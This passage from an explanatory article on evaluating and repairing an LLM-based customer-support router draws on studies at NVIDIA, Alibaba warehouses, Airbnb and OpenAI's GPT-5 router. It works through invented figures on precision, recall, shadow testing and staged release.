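At NVIDIA, Shukla and colleagues used an LLM to look for mistakes among past routing decisions. It flagged 140 decisions, of which 32 were actually mistakes. The paper gives the LLM's detection rate as 77%, but by these counts 77% is the share of flags that were false alarms. A support desk that uses an LLM to find routing errors should have a person check the flagged decisions before training on them.

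Shukla and colleagues combined the 32 corrections with 729 other examples, removed duplicates and split the remaining 685 into 60% for training and 40% for testing. They then replaced the 70-billion-parameter model in NVIDIA's router with one of 8 billion parameters. The smaller model was 14% accurate before training and 96% accurate afterwards, the same as the old router. It also cut the time per decision from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds.

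Even the matching scores may be weak evidence of accuracy. NVInfo also received 729 thumbs-up ratings, so the 729 examples may be the questions that received those ratings, with the old router's choices counted as correct. The old router would then automatically have scored about 96% (729 of 761), and the new one could have matched that score by imitating the old one's choices. Shukla and colleagues show that the question about Canadian vacation days now reaches the right component, but they don't report a score for the corrected questions as a group.

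When a support desk changes its router to cover a missing category, it needs to measure accuracy on that category separately. A router that got every closed-account refund wrong and everything else right would still be 99.4% accurate overall.

### Designing around predicted overrides

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes using overrides to change a system's instructions in advance. At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm told workers which box to use for each order and how to pack it. Workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, and at other times they couldn't follow the instructions precisely or didn't want to. The researchers trained a model to predict when workers would switch to a larger box, then adjusted the instructions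 for those packages.

The researchers randomly assigned orders to the redesigned algorithm or the original. Among the targeted packages, where the model expected a switch, the redesign cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%. According to a summary of the paper on the Kellogg School of Management's website, which lists it under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), the experiment involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. The summary gives the switching rates as 30.1% and 24.5%, which is almost the same reduction.

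The shorter packing time is stronger evidence of an improvement than the lower switching rate. A company can reduce overrides by having its software recommend whatever people would have chosen. If the invented desk's router learned to file closed-account refunds under "payment problem", overrides would fall but customers would not benefit.

The experiment also suggests that if agents override a correct label because the procedure that follows is awkward, the desk can simplify the procedure instead of changing the router.

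### When switching isn't a correction

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. OpenAI said it continuously trained this router on signals including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

A user may switch to the slower model because she received a wrong answer or wants more detail. She may switch to the fast one because she is in a hurry or thinks the reasoning was unnecessary. Training on these switches can fit the router to people's preferences, but it can't show how often the router misjudged a question.

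User complaints about the GPT-5 launch also reflected both real faults and preferences. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that users objected to losing control over which model they used and missed older models they had grown attached to. OpenAI brought back one of those models, GPT-4o, and said it had fixed buggy routing.

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap plan. Their requests then went to the fast model unless the user chose another model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a WIRED report in which a source said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Soon after launch, the router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%,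 which also made it more expensive to run. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching at first. In March 2026 OpenAI moved it to a configuration menu, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). By October 2026 most users chose for themselves how much the model should think. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists a setting for automatic extra thinking in the Business plan, but not for Plus or Pro subscribers on the web.

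These sources don't give the weight of model switches in the router's training, so we can't tell from them whether that signal helped or hurt. A router can send more questions to a stronger model and still lose users, so a company has to measure correctness and preference separately.

The Airbnb pilot offers a partial remedy. Training on the drafts that support agents clearly preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When Zhao and colleagues kept only preferences for drafts that agents had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy was 0.137, both above their starting values. What people do with an answer can therefore be a useful check on their stated preferences. For the invented desk, the equivalent check is whether an override led to the resolution the customer needed.

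### Testing on later requests

The desk should test the new router first on requests that arrived after the training period. If it trains on September's requests, it can test on October's. A random split would put messages from the same week, and perhaps the same customer, in both the training and test sets, which would make the test too easy. The expert should also leave out of the test any request she used to write the new label's definition.

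Artificial requests are a poor substitute for real ones in a test. Shukla and colleagues also repaired the component of NVInfo that rewords questions. They had an LLM turn four real failures into 5,000 artificial examples, then used 80% for training and 10% for testing. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, but the training and test examples came from the same four failures, so the gain may not carry over to real employees' questions. A desk with only a few real examples of a category could generate more for training, but it should save some of the real ones for the test.

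### Running the new router silently

Next, the new router can label live requests while the old router still makes every decision. The software stores both labels, and customers and support agents notice no change. Reviewers can then focus on the requests where the labels differ, because when the labels match, both routers are right or both are wrong.

ByteDance ran its old and new versions together in November and December 2024 and escalated a ticket if either version recommended it. This reduces the risk of missing a serious ticket, but specialists get the false alarms from both versions.

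Suppose the invented desk runs its new router silently alongside the old one for a month, on 100,000 requests. The routers disagree on 1,000 requests, and the expert reviews each disagreement without knowing which router chose which label.

| Requests where the routers disagree (invented) | Total | New router right | Old router right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New router chose the closed-account label | 700 | 480 | 220 | 0 |
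| New router chose another category | 300 | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 360 | 60 |

The new label catches 480 of the month's 600 closed-account refunds, so its recall is 80%. It also captures 220 requests that don't belong to it, so its precision is 480/700, or 69%. Elsewhere, the new router corrects 100 of the old router's mistakes but makes 140 new ones. The desk should find out which descriptions caused the new mistakes before it releases the router. Overall, the new router gets 220 more requests right, a gain of only 0.22 percentage points.

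Precision is easy to measure because the expert can read all 700 requests with the new label. Recall is much harder to measure because the 120 refunds that the label missed are among the other 99,300 requests, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them. The desk can find more by searching the payments records again.

Whether 69% precision is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong transfer does. An ordinary refund question given the new label goes to the payments team, so the customer waits for a person instead of getting an immediate answer. The desk could require more confidence before the router uses the label. If a stricter threshold caught 420 refunds and mislabeled 70 other requests, recall would fall to 70% and precision would rise to 86%. The desk would lose 60 correct decisions and avoid 150 wrong ones. The original threshold is therefore better only if the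 harm from a wrong transfer is less than 60/150, or 40%, of the benefit from a correct one.

### Releasing it to some customers

To find out whether customers get their money sooner, the desk needs a limited release, because the old router still routes their requests during a silent test. The desk could use the new router for a randomly chosen 10% of customers for a month and keep the old one for the rest. Choosing customers instead of individual requests keeps each person on the same router throughout the test.

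The desk should identify closed-account refunds the same way in both groups, then compare their outcomes. It can't rely on the new label, which the old router never assigns, but it can use the payments records. Suppose these show 60 such refunds in the new router's group and 540 in the old router's group. If 48 of the 60 customers (80%) have their money within a month, compared with 270 of the 540 (50%), the difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 41. That is clear enough to justify a wider release.

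Before the limited release, the desk should decide what would make it stop the release, such as a backlog at the payments team or a rise in complaints about ordinary refunds. Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing changes to small groups first and having a defined procedure for returning to the previous version. The previous version has to include the prompt, category descriptions and thresholds as well as the model, since any of them can change a decision.

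### Auditing again after release

Once the new router handles all requests, the desk needs a fresh random audit of overridden, accepted and unseen decisions, weighted as before. It can't reuse the requests from the first audit, because it used them to train or adjust the router.

The router can also apply the new label to requests that the label wasn't meant to cover. For example, it might file refunds to expired cards under "refund to a closed account", and the payments team might handle them without changing the label. These cases wouldn't appear in the override log, but a random audit could find them, along with missing categories that have emerged since the first audit.

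### Why the override rate is a poor measure of the repair

Before the repair, agents overrode 120 of the 600 closed-account refunds. If the new label prevents 80% of those overrides, the month's total falls by 96, from 2,000 to 1,904. If agents still see 40,000 requests, the override rate falls from 5% to 4.76%.

A change that small is hard to distinguish from chance. If the router stayed the same and overrides varied only at random, two months' totals would differ by more than 96 about one time in eight. A product launch or a group of new employees could easily cause a larger change.

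The override rate could even rise after a successful repair. The router wrongly gives the new label to 220 requests, and if agents override 132 of them, the total would be 2,036 overrides, more than before the repair, even though requests from 480 customers with closed accounts now get the right label from the start. Most of the benefit goes to customers whose requests never produced an override, so the desk should judge the repair by the share of closed-account refunds it reissues within a month and by the number of other requests that wrongly get the new label.
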